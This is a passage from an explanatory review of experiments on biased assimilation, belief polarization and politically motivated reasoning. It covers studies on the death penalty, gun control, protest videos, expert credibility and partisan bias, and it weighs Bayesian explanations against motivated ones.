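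Thinking about a subject may also change people's views without any new evidence. Kuhn and Lao's data in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* suggest that this accounts for all the change in experiments with mixed evidence. If so, people who spent the same time thinking about the death penalty but read no studies would have changed their views just as much, but the 1979 experiment had no such group.

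*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2015) reports an experiment in which over 600 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, some of them ambiguous. After each summary, they rated which side it supported on a 16-point scale. Their ratings followed their prior beliefs, with people at opposite ends of the range of priors differing by about 0.8 standard deviations. Beliefs about climate change were more widely spread after the reading than before it (p = 0.04), but beliefs about the death penalty were not (p = 0.45).

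Fryer and his co-authors explain the widening disagreement by how people remember evidence. Suppose someone who leans toward deterrence meets eight studies. Two clearly support deterrence, three clearly contradict it and three are ambiguous. If she remembers the ambiguous ones as ambiguous, the clear evidence is three to two against deterrence. But if she interprets each ambiguous study in light of her view and remembers only the interpretation, her opinion counts twice, and she will recall five studies for deterrence and three against. Someone who leans the other way would recall six studies against deterrence and two for it. The paper shows that with enough ambiguous evidence, two such people can become almost certain of opposite answers.

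Biased reading could plausibly polarize beliefs this way, and the climate result is the best evidence for it among experiments of this kind, but it is not strong evidence. Lord and colleagues chose people with firm views, while Fryer and colleagues accepted anyone, so some of the widening may come from people who started with no opinion and formed one. Kuhn and Lao would not count that as polarization. More than half of Fryer's participants moved away from the average belief on at least one of the two topics, but people changing their answers at random would often do the same. Again, no comparison group read something else.

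### Giving people different evidence

The effect of evidence on a person is the difference between what she thinks after reading it and what she would have thought at that moment without it. Nobody can observe both, but researchers can assign evidence at random and compare the groups' average views. Guess and Coppock used this approach to look for backlash, which they define as evidence pushing people away from the conclusion it supports. Theories of motivated reasoning suggest that backlash is most likely among people who already disagree with the evidence, so Guess and Coppock analysed supporters and opponents separately in three experiments.

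The gun-control experiment ran in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. A third of the participants saw no evidence. The others saw graphs from an invented article that plotted gun deaths and assaults in each state against the strictness of its gun laws. In one version, states with stricter laws had fewer deaths and assaults, and in the other they had more.

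In the minimum-wage experiment, 1,169 online participants each watched two videos. Some saw two arguing for a higher minimum wage, two arguing against it, or one of each, while a placebo group saw two dull videos about legal requirements. The presenters included the video blogger John Green and former US Secretary of Labor Robert Reich.

The death-penalty experiment used an adapted version of the 1979 materials. Each of its 686 participants read two reports. The finding in each report was either that the death penalty lowered crime, that it raised crime, or that the data showed no pattern, which gives six possible pairs. The exact replication consisted of the 118 people who drew one favourable and one unfavourable report.

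*Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight corrections, which supply the participant counts for these two online experiments and replace a table the journal had printed with the wrong contents. None of them changes a conclusion. A separate correction addressed a coding error that had made the standard deviations in the gun-control experiment inaccurate.

The next table shows how far evidence moved each group, after adjusting for participants' characteristics. "For" means evidence for stricter gun laws, a higher minimum wage or deterrence.

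| | Opponents, evidence for | Opponents, evidence against | Supporters, evidence for | Supporters, evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share supporting stricter gun laws | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Preferred minimum wage, in dollars | +0.60 | −0.70 | +1.40 | −1.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7), per report | +0.31 | −0.20 | +0.12 | −0.36 |

Every estimated effect was in the direction of the evidence. In the death-penalty experiment, replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents, a pattern known as parallel updating. Each side also responded more to evidence against its own view, though perhaps only because people near the end of a scale have little room to move further out. The same change of reports had a smaller effect on support for the death penalty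 itself, raising it by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the figure for opponents rests on estimates that are not statistically significant. The effect may be smaller because people can favour or oppose executions for reasons unrelated to crime rates.

The gun-control results are the least informative. Neither kind of evidence detectably changed anyone's score on an index of several policy questions. The fall of 7 percentage points among supporters is clear, but Guess and Coppock had not planned the analysis that found it.

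Across both outcomes in each experiment, 23 of the 24 estimates for supporters and opponents ran in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were significant at the 5% level. The exception was a negligible shift on the gun-control index. Guess and Coppock report that a count this lopsided would almost never occur by chance, but their test treats the 24 estimates as independent even though each participant contributed to more than one. They also found no backlash when they split the samples by party or by strength of opinion. The appendix records one apparent case in the gun-control data, among people who said the issue mattered little to them, but it disappears after correcting for the number of tests.

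The same data can be used to test Lord and colleagues' claim more closely. If mixed evidence polarizes, one report on each side should raise belief in deterrence among supporters and lower it among opponents. Compared with two inconclusive reports, it raised belief by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, though only the figure for opponents was statistically significant. In the minimum-wage experiment, one video from each side raised the preferred wage by 49 cents among supporters and 60 cents among opponents, compared with the placebo videos. Some of that increase may come from hearing higher figures mentioned, but it is not polarization, because both groups moved in the same direction. However, opinions were more widely spread among people who saw the two older presenters argue opposite sides than in the placebo group, which could be a sign of polarization. Guess and Coppock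 reply that this would also happen if everyone moved in the same direction but some moved further than others.

The 118 people in the replication said that they had polarized, but the comparison between groups shows that evidence moved both sides in the same direction. Guess and Coppock think the missing comparison group matters more here than the use of self-reports. They get the same result from the random comparison whichever measure of change they use. A supporter may say that her support has grown no matter what she reads, but if she would say so less emphatically after two unfavourable reports than after two favourable ones, the evidence has still moved her in the expected direction.

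Experiments of this kind can demonstrate backlash but cannot rule it out, because an average can hide a few people who move away from the evidence. Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to predict each participant's response from characteristics such as party and age. It predicted that 93% of people would move toward favourable evidence (between 98% and nearly 100% when the errata's compiler reran it) and that 77% would move toward unfavourable evidence. None of the predicted movements away from the evidence was distinguishable from zero. But the model uses only the characteristics recorded in the survey, and two people who match on all of them could still react differently.

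A more serious worry is that short, dry summaries of research do not resemble political argument. Guess and Coppock suspect that evidence might polarize people where the two sides routinely insult each other. Velez and Liu (2024) came closer to such conditions in *Confronting core issues*, which used a language model to write arguments on issues that participants cared deeply about. Participants who read a random mixture of arguments for and against their position did not polarize and became slightly less certain. Political Science Now's summary of the work, *What drives polarization*, attributes the polarization that did occur in other experiments to intensity and, above all, hostility.

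The biased ratings don't require such special conditions. They appear among Stanford students in the 1970s, Austrian students and American online workers, on subjects as different as the death penalty and video games, and *Seeing the same evidence differently* described the effect as well established in 2026. The ratings are harder to interpret, because unbiased readers like Ruth and Carl would produce them too.

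### Considering the opposite

Lopsided ratings still matter when someone has to judge which of two studies or advocates is better. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to correct them. In this follow-up, which Kunda describes, imagining the opposite result helped but an instruction to be objective did not. The researchers proposed that people go wrong because the other possibility does not occur to them. If so, an appeal to fairness does not help someone who already thinks she is being fair.

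Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. Besides giving instructions, they tried materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and these also reduced bias more than asking people to be fair and unbiased did. Eagerness to please the experimenter does not explain the difference, because a request to be fair makes the experimenter's hopes more obvious and so should have reduced bias more. One experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, rather than their views on social issues. People usually have little reason to want a particular answer about personality, yet the same remedy worked. This suggests that biased assimilation happens at least partly because people don't think of the opposite possibility, rather than because they want a particular conclusion.

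There appears to be no direct replication of the experiment on social issues. Evidence on related biases is mixed. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later judgements toward it. Among people who had seen a high number, those who considered the opposite rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average, against 6.21 for the others, and put their chance of using the supplier again at 68% instead of 74%. The two groups' ratings of its service hardly differed. The differences that the paper reports as significant are significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the expected direction.

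It is also uncertain why the technique works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce bias, describes two possibilities. People who have thought of an opposing answer may settle on an answer between it and their own, or they may feel less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would look like fairness in an experiment whose two studies are equally good. If one study were much better, either could make a reader's ratings of the two too similar.

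## Experiments that ask people to rate and rebut arguments

In the 1979 experiment, participants read ready-made criticisms of both studies, so the results could not show how much fault they would have found on their own. Later experimenters left out the criticisms, gave people short arguments, and recorded how much effort people put into resisting them.

### Measuring disconfirmation bias

These experiments use up to three measures. Participants rate the strength of each argument and list the thoughts it prompts, while a computer times their reading. Coders who do not know the participants' views then classify the thoughts as supporting or refuting the argument. The ratings can reveal biased assimilation, while reading times and refuting thoughts indicate the extra effort that marks disconfirmation bias.

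In their first experiment, Edwards and Smith used all three with 54 students at the University of Michigan, who had stated their views four to six weeks earlier. The students read 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues, each with a single premise. The argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death. The argument for keeping it was that an executed person can never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether it was true.

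On five of the issues, including abortion and hitting children, students with clear views rated arguments against their position roughly half as strong as arguments for it, and took significantly longer to read the opposing arguments. Neither effect appeared on the other two issues, random alcohol checks on drivers and the execution of murderers under 16. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about these.

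The students then had three minutes per issue to list their thoughts. On the same five issues, they listed more refuting thoughts when they disagreed with the position. But while listing them, they could see only the argument's conclusion, so the counts partly reflect how much a person can say against a position they reject, rather than what they noticed while reading. The reading times were measured as the students read, though people may also read slowly because an argument is unfamiliar. Edwards and Smith reply that longer reading times went with longer lists of thoughts.

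The second experiment used only the argument about innocent people, with 85 Brown University students who had scored close to average on a factual test about the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty, whose position the argument opposed, listed 5.21 thoughts on average, and opponents listed 3.45. Supporters listed an average of 4.02 refuting thoughts. Opponents listed 2.62 supporting thoughts and 1.11 refuting ones, so they had some objections even to an argument for their own side.

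Supporters with strong feelings about the subject rated the argument lower and listed more thoughts refuting it than supporters whose views were just as extreme but less emotional. They also repeated themselves more. In the first experiment, for example, one student defending adoption by gay couples wrote that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. A person who counts one objection twice will think the case against an argument is stronger than it is.

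The effect of emotion suggests that what people want to believe influences how they judge arguments, and Hutmacher and colleagues likewise expect motivated reasoning to be strongest where a view is central to a person's identity. However, the experimenters measured the students' feelings rather than assigning them, so passionate supporters may have differed from calm ones in other ways. Edwards and Smith's model does not specify why people defend their beliefs.

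Given the instructions, the ratings could also have an explanation other than bias. The risk to innocent people is a reason to abolish the death penalty only if it outweighs the good the penalty does. A supporter who thinks executions save many lives can honestly answer that the conclusion does not follow.

### Gun control and affirmative action

Taber and Lodge published two experiments in 2006, with 126 and 136 students, that extended these methods to gun control and affirmative action. Participants were told to set their feelings aside and be fair, then rated arguments on both sides of one issue. They still rated arguments for their own side as stronger, which Taber and Lodge call the prior attitude effect. They also spent longer on opposing arguments and raised more objections to them, while mostly accepting arguments for their own side without criticism.

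On the other issue, participants chose what to read. They could see who had supplied each argument, such as the National Rifle Association, but had to select it to read it. The most politically knowledgeable participants took 70 to 75% of their arguments from like-minded sources. People may reasonably prefer sources they think are more accurate, as Druckman and McGrath point out about conservative media. But the experimenters had asked participants to be even-handed so that they could explain the debate to other students, and that task would require the other side's arguments at least as much as their own.

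People who choose their own sources can come to disagree more, even if they judge everything they read fairly. Suppose two people start at even odds and each reads four reports, three from their own side and one from the other. If both give every report the likelihood ratio of 2.85 from the earlier example, one ends at a probability of 0.89 and the other at 0.11. Their mistake, if they made one, was to treat the reports as a fair sample. The National Rifle Association's position was predictable, so its conclusion alone should count for almost nothing, and only the content of its argument can be informative.

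Taber and Lodge found polarization after both tasks, mainly among participants with the most political knowledge or the strongest prior attitudes. Unlike Lord and colleagues, they measured attitudes before and after. When participants chose their own sources, the two sides read different things, so the result is not polarization in the strict sense. The result from the rating task is more important because everyone read arguments from both sides. Random error in the first measurement would also tend to bring the two sides closer together, which is the opposite of what they found. But the study again had no comparison group, and dividing samples of this size by knowledge or attitude leaves only a few dozen people in each group.

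It is also unclear why knowledge should make people more biased. Taber and Lodge's explanation is that knowledgeable people have more material with which to argue back. Feelings could produce the same pattern, because in Edwards and Smith's first experiment students who said they knew more about an issue also felt more strongly about it, on all seven issues. When Edwards and Smith held knowledge roughly constant, feelings still made a difference. (Whether skill with numbers makes partisan bias worse is a separate dispute.)

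Later experiments have reproduced the biased ratings much more consistently than the polarization. Palmer (2019), in *Driven to Extremes?*, gave people arguments only for or only against legalising marijuana and found both biased processing and polarization. The effects varied only with how readily people's prior beliefs came to mind. This fits Edwards and Smith's model better than the idea that political knowledge plays a special role. By contrast, Coppock (2016) found in 20 survey experiments that persuasive messages moved people in the intended direction whatever their initial beliefs.

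### Separating quality from agreement

In the experiments so far, the arguments on each side were meant to be about equally good. Those experiments can show that agreement affects ratings, but not whether it matters more than quality. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, have tried to find out by varying both.

In the first of three experiments in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants said how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and then rated one argument about each claim. Good arguments offered statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with the claim affected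 their ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did. Stating their beliefs first may have made participants think they were supposed to use them, but the result was the same in the second experiment, where half the participants rated the arguments first.

*Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) compared how 152 American participants judged two kinds of bad argument. Every argument was 75 words long. The inconsistent ones put a strong point against the conclusion between points in favour of it. For example, one opened with the claim that abortions are safe and protect lives, followed it with the claim that abortion promotes the idea that human lives are disposable, and ended with the conclusion that abortion should remain legal. The appeals to authority relied on the support of someone such as Joe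 Biden.

On a six-point scale, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above authority-based ones. Ratings changed by about 0.325 points for each step on the seven-point belief scale, or 1.95 points from one end to the other. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 112 people, using only the good and inconsistent arguments, and reported it in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*.

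| Comparison | Participants | Largest effect of belief | Effect of quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and authority-based arguments, 2024 | 152 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| Good and inconsistent arguments, 2024 | 152 | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Good and inconsistent arguments, 2025 | 112 | 1.20 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

The ratio would be smaller if the bad arguments were worse. It also compares the most extreme believers and disbelievers, and most people disagree less than that. If someone with no opinion would rate the two sides' arguments alike, the 2024 figures imply that strength of opinion determines whether agreement or quality matters more to someone judging between two advocates. A reader who is certain of a claim would rate an appeal to authority on her own side about 0.5 points above a good argument against her, but a reader who leans only one step from the middle of the scale would rate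 the good opposing argument about 0.8 points higher.

The third experiment Hedrih describes had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. As a stricter check, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each inconsistent argument contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants still preferred the version that matched their politics, which differences in the evidence can hardly explain. Prior beliefs could produce this preference even if participants had no wish to reach a particular conclusion, and Deans-Browne, Roth and their co-authors accept that the preference need not be irrational.

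These experiments also test whether people examine uncongenial arguments closely and accept congenial ones with little scrutiny. If they do, they should notice more of the flaws in uncongenial arguments, and the gap in ratings between good and bad arguments should be wider when the arguments are uncongenial. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 experiment found this. Agreement seemed to raise ratings by about the same amount for good and bad arguments. The samples may have been too small to detect a modest difference, or the flaws may have been obvious without much effort. But the result fits poorly with Taber and Lodge's account of uncritical acceptance.

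The result may also depend on how the ratings are analyzed. In their talk *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann reduced the ratings to two categories, strong and weak, and measured how well these separated good arguments from bad ones. People with stronger beliefs separated the two better, a pattern that had not shown up in the full ratings.

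The 2025 experiment also tested whether the ratings were lopsided because a congenial argument reminded readers of other points in its favour, which they then credited to the argument. If so, in a surprise memory test they should have been quicker to say that they had seen congenial statements before, whether or not they had read them. Beliefs did not consistently affect memory in this way, and may have influenced it only when the test was difficult.

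### When extra scrutiny is justified

Even if people work harder on arguments they disagree with, that alone does not show they are biased. Edwards and Smith describe people as choosing between accepting an argument at face value and searching it for a flaw. Searching takes effort, so it is worthwhile only when a flaw is likely enough. Suppose a reader gains 10 units of value from finding a serious flaw and loses 2 from the effort of a thorough search. She should search whenever she thinks the chance of a flaw is above 20%. If she puts the chance at 40% for an argument whose conclusion surprises her and at 10% for one whose conclusion she expected, she should search only the first.

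Edwards and Smith give the example of a psychologist whose experiment finds no sign of a well-established effect. The psychologist will probably spend a long time looking for what went wrong, and is right to do so, because a faulty procedure is the more likely explanation. If the effect had appeared as usual, an equally long search would probably have been a waste of time.

This defence justifies the effort but not everything a person may do afterwards. The reader who searched only the surprising argument for flaws has to remember that the other one, which she never checked, still has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If she searched thoroughly and found nothing, she should now trust the surprising argument's reasoning more than the expected argument's, even if she still doubts the surprising conclusion. A biased reader would keep searching until she found something to object to,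 or would reject the argument anyway.

A supporter of the death penalty would also be biased if she applied different standards to the same flaw. She might spend an hour on a study that found no deterrence and dismiss it because it compares only ten pairs of states. If she then accepts a study that found deterrence, knowing that it also compares only ten pairs, she has not judged the two fairly. The number of pairs may be a good objection, but it applies equally to both studies. She could make the same mistake even if she spent only a few minutes on each.

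The defence also assumes that the reader formed her prior beliefs reasonably. Edwards and Smith, like Stanovich, doubt that this is always true, and they mention abortion and gay rights. Taber and Lodge accept that some scepticism toward uncongenial arguments is reasonable, but think it becomes bias when it makes people unreasonably resistant to change, and especially when it leads them to avoid the other side's information. The defence does not cover avoidance, because someone who avoids an argument is not holding it to a higher standard.

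Reading times and lists of objections measure effort, so they cannot show how strong an argument must be for a reader to accept it. Ratings come closer to measuring that standard, but only if the arguments on the two sides have the same flaws. The reordered arguments in Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment very nearly met this condition.

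## Experiments that change only the conclusion or its political meaning

Researchers can ensure that the evidence for each side has the same flaws by using the same evidence for both. In an outcome-switching experiment, every participant sees the same study or data, but researchers randomly assign which conclusion it supports. If supporters and opponents of gun control swap their opinions of a study's methods when its result changes, the methods cannot be the reason. In a variant, the evidence stays the same and only its political meaning changes. Kahan and his colleagues have used such designs in much of their work on identity-protective cognition. Critics accept that the experiments produce large gaps between the two sides, but doubt that a wish to side with one's group causes them.

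### The protest film

In *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) asked about 200 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary case in which demonstrators were suing the police for breaking up their protest. The police said the demonstrators had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, while the demonstrators said they had only chanted and argued. All the jurors watched the same video. Half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed it showed students outside a campus recruitment centre protesting against the rule that then excluded openly gay people from the US military.

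The researchers had trouble finding a film that suited both stories, because the two kinds of protester tend to look different. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, they cut their film from 90 minutes of footage shot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a crowd of counter-demonstrators met members of the Westboro Baptist Church, which is known for its hostility to gay people. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever story they heard.

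Kahan sorts people by their values rather than by party, using one scale from hierarchical to egalitarian and another from individualist to communitarian. In a passage quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers report that egalitarian individualists mostly thought the protesters were blocking the entrance to the abortion clinic, while hierarchical communitarians thought they were not. When the building was a recruitment centre, the two groups gave the opposite answers. People with the other two combinations of values showed similar reversals.

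Jurors with opposite values disagreed about the film, but they might have disagreed about any film, for instance if one group is quicker to call behaviour threatening. The disagreement between jurors with the same values is more informative because they differed only in what they believed the protest was about. They still disagreed about whether protesters had shouted in people's faces. Kahan sees this as a problem for free-speech law, which lets the state punish intimidation but not an offensive message. Jurors cannot apply that rule fairly if an offensive message makes them see intimidation.

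### Experts with the same credentials

*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) applied the idea to trust in experts. About 1,500 American adults read about fictional scientists who had written books on climate change, nuclear waste disposal, or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Each scientist had a doctorate from one leading university, was a professor at another, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Participants were randomly assigned an extract from the book that described the risk as either high or low. They imagined that a friend was thinking of reading the book, and said whether they agreed that its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

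When the climate scientist described the risk as high, egalitarian communitarians were over 70 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to call him an expert. When he described the evidence as unsettled, they were over 50 points less likely to do so. Whether participants saw the scientists who wrote about nuclear waste and guns as experts also depended on what those scientists concluded.

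The experiment may explain why, in the survey that Carter and McKenna cite, the American left and right disagreed about what most scientists think. People who count only scientists who share their view as experts will honestly report that most experts agree with them.

### Liberals and conservatives

In both experiments the bias appeared on both sides. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants to test whether this is generally true. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except that it either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between suiting a person's politics and receiving a higher rating was r = 0.245. If equal numbers of people saw each version, the ratings differed by about half a standard deviation, and a person whose version suited their politics would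 give a higher rating than a person whose version challenged theirs about 64% of the time. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

An earlier study by Kahan, *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (2013), had similar results. Participants read that either people who accept climate change or people who doubt it score better on a short reasoning test, then judged whether the test was a valid measure of open-mindedness. Conservatives were no more likely than liberals to be swayed by the reported result, and the two groups did equally well on the test.

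Baron and Jost replied to Ditto and his co-authors in *False Equivalence* (2019). Most of the researchers whose experiments went into the average had not set out to compare left and right. They had picked topics and written materials for other purposes, in ways that Baron and Jost think made a difference between the two sides unlikely to appear. On this view, the 51 experiments do not fairly represent the evidence that liberals and conservatives meet in real life. Baron and Jost also argue that calling a judgment biased makes no sense without a standard of accuracy, since it can be rational to trust a study less because it contradicts what one already has reason to believe.

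Ditto and his colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered many of the central issues in American politics, and that a fair comparison requires conditions in which both sides have a similar motive and opportunity to be biased. They also said that they had chosen the studies that were hardest to explain as rational reasoning, and that most scientists and lay people regard such results as bias.

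Both sides of the sampling dispute can be right, because a tendency that liberals and conservatives share may still mislead one group more than the other. Suppose each group dismisses a third of the sound studies that contradict it. If, on some subject, 80 of 100 sound studies contradict one group and 20 contradict the other, the first group will dismiss about 27 sound studies and the second about 7. Balanced materials can measure the tendency, but they can't show which group it misleads more. The reply about rationality is weaker, because a pattern isn't necessarily biased just because most people would call it biased.

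### What else changes with the conclusion

Kahan has urged sceptics to stop attacking badly designed studies and criticise those that follow his recommended design, which he says its users developed with the earlier flaws in mind. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise that design, outcome switching, along with party-cue experiments, in which identical information comes with an endorsement from one party or the other.

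A randomized experiment can show that a motive caused a difference only if the random assignment affected people's answers through that motive alone. Statisticians call this assumption excludability, and Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often violate it. Changing the conclusion changes which side the evidence helps, but also how well the evidence fits what each participant already believes, and either change could alter the ratings.

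Ruth and Carl, the hypothetical readers who disagree about the death penalty, show that prior beliefs alone can produce a large gap, even between people who don't care what the answer is. After one report that the penalty deters murder, Ruth's trust in the source rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and Carl's falls to 0.44. If they then have to say whether they agree that the source is reliable, Ruth says yes and Carl says no. The share who agree would differ by 100 percentage points between a hundred people like Ruth and a hundred like Carl, a larger gap than in the expert study.

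A similar explanation could apply to the film. Suppose a juror thinks that protesters block the entrance at 60% of clinic protests but only 20% of campus protests, and sees a confusing scene that is twice as likely if protesters are blocking the door than if they are not. By Bayes' rule, she should be 75% confident that they are blocking it if she thinks the building is a clinic, and 33% confident if she thinks it is a campus recruitment centre. A juror with the opposite expectations would reach the opposite verdicts. Expectations should matter less when the footage is clearer, so they explain a dispute about a half-blocked doorway better than one about whether someone screamed in a pedestrian's face.

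Kahan's best answer is that group loyalty, unlike confirmation bias, should divide people even on subjects they have no real opinion about. He points to an experiment on nanotechnology that he and his colleagues published in 2009. Most participants knew little about the subject, and those given no information showed no cultural divide over its risks and benefits. Among those who read the same balanced information, hierarchical individualists were more favourable towards nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians. This experiment had the comparison group that the 1979 death-penalty study lacked, so it is better evidence of polarization. But it does not entirely rule out the influence of prior beliefs. Someone who thinks industries usually hide the dangers of their products has a belief that applies to nanotechnology, even if she has never heard the word.

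Tappin and colleagues argue that these two designs often cannot distinguish politically motivated reasoning from other explanations. They do not conclude that such reasoning is absent. To isolate a motive, an experiment has to make people's prior beliefs irrelevant or vary the motive while keeping their information the same.

### Messages that should not change anyone's trust

*The Fake News Effect* reports an experiment by Thaler that makes prior beliefs irrelevant. People guessed the answer to a question, read a message about their guess, and judged whether the message came from an accurate source or a false one. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people and asked for the rate in 2016. A Republican might guess 60, read that the answer is greater than 60, and then have to judge whether the source was accurate.

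Her guess already reflects her belief that crime rose under Obama, so the message should not change her trust in its source, however strong her opinions are. This is also true of people who give their prior beliefs too much weight or respond too little to all new evidence. If she still trusts a message that says "greater" more than one that says "less", the most likely reason is what she wants to be true.

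In June 2018, 1,300 Americans completed the experiment on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Thaler kept the 987 who passed simple attention and comprehension checks, and his main analyses used the 897 who preferred one party to the other. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning $10. On nine political topics, including refugees, gun laws and racial discrimination, they rated messages that favoured their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Their ratings of messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the findings.

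Participants also trusted false messages more than true ones on political topics, by about 6 points. This can happen because someone whose wish has already pushed their guess too high would like to hear that the answer is higher still, and only the false source will say so. The same wish that helped produce the error can then make the person less likely to correct it.

The method relies heavily on participants guessing honestly and carefully. Suppose the Republican guesses 60 to avoid seeming extreme, but thinks there is a 55% chance that the rate was higher. A perfect Bayesian in her position would give "greater" a 55% chance of being true and "less" a 45% chance, a gap of 10 points. Partisans who consistently toned down their guesses by this much could produce the whole result without motivated reasoning. Participants had a financial reason not to do this, and Thaler's checks suggest that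 misreported guesses do not explain the finding.

The 9-point difference is not directly comparable with the 70-point difference in the expert study, because Thaler measured average probability, while Kahan and his colleagues measured how many people agreed with a statement. If many people are close to switching between agreeing and disagreeing, a small change in probability can change many of their answers.

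### Changing the order of information

People seldom receive messages like Thaler's outside a laboratory. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, devised a test that works with ordinary political information. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which someone learns two facts doesn't affect their final belief, because multiplying the odds by two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. This is true even if one fact changes how the person interprets the other.

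Motivated reasoning can make the order of information matter. A voter who already knows that her party supports a proposal may pay little attention to an argument against it. If she reads the argument first, she does not yet know that it is unwelcome, and she may not reconsider it when she later learns of the endorsement. The endorsement should then have more effect when it comes before the argument.

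For the first experiment, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans online. Each participant considered six real ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Every proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could choose which ones to mention without deceiving anyone. Some participants saw two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, and others saw the reverse. Participants also read a short passage giving a reason for or against the proposal. Before and after reading this information, they said how likely they were to vote for the proposal.

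Participants showed all the familiar signs of motivated reasoning. They rated reasons that fitted their own view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and endorsements affected their votes more than twice as much as reasons did. But endorsements had no more effect when participants saw them before the reasons, either in the whole sample or in groups divided by party and prior belief. Seeing the endorsement first also didn't help participants remember reasons that fitted their view.

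The second experiment, also with 1,500 people, replaced endorsements with a writing task. Participants had to argue for or against each of three proposals, with the side assigned at random, and were told they could earn a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than someone else's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points the endorsement or assigned side shifted people's stated chance of voting for a proposal.

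| | Learned before the other information | Learned after it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement by own party rather than the other party | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Having to argue for the proposal rather than against it | 11.8 | 7.1 |

The difference in the top row could easily be chance, but the one in the bottom row is clearly significant. Having to argue for a proposal made people like it more even when they learned their side last, perhaps only because they had talked themselves into it or wanted to seem consistent. The effect was 4.7 points larger among those who knew their side from the start, which suggests that they also handled the information differently. Their beliefs shifted toward their assigned side as they read, and this shift accounts for about half of the order effect, although Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis.

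Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than most people think and arises mainly when people are arguing. More tentatively, they suggest that researchers should worry less about voters and more about politicians and activists, whose job is to argue.

The null result for endorsements is less decisive than it looks, because the order effect could only have been small. When the endorsement came second, people who read a favourable reason were about 4 points more willing to vote for a proposal than people who read an unfavourable one, so a single reason changed willingness by about 2 points. If people who knew their party's position had ignored every reason against it, the order effect would have been only about 2 points. The data rule out an effect much above 1 point, so people did not dismiss unwelcome reasons entirely, but they may have given them,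 say, two-thirds of their proper weight. The proposals also had no strong prior association with either party, and people may react differently to an endorsement on abortion or guns.

The second experiment used four pieces of information, so bias could have a larger effect. By the same calculation, ignoring every unhelpful piece would have produced an order effect of about 5 points, close to the 4.7 observed. But knowing one's side did not significantly weaken the effect of the information as a whole, so something besides dismissal probably contributed, perhaps the extra time people had to think up points of their own.

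An order effect can also arise without a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Little and Nunnari mention a 1972 experiment in which people remembered vague sentences about arranging things into groups better if they knew beforehand that the subject was laundry. Knowing beforehand which side to argue could similarly help people notice useful facts, just as a question about a job for an extravert brings extraverted behaviour to mind. If so, people who knew their side beforehand should also have remembered the useful facts better, but any advantage was small and not statistically significant. They were, however, more likely to use those facts in their written arguments.

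## Data-reading experiments on whether numeracy worsens partisan bias

A 2012 survey of Americans by Kahan and colleagues found that opinion about the dangers of climate change divided along cultural lines, and that the divide was widest among people with the highest scores for scientific literacy and numeracy (the ability and readiness to reason correctly with numbers). This is the reverse of what we would expect if people disagreed about risks mainly because they did not understand the science, since those who understood it best should then disagree least.

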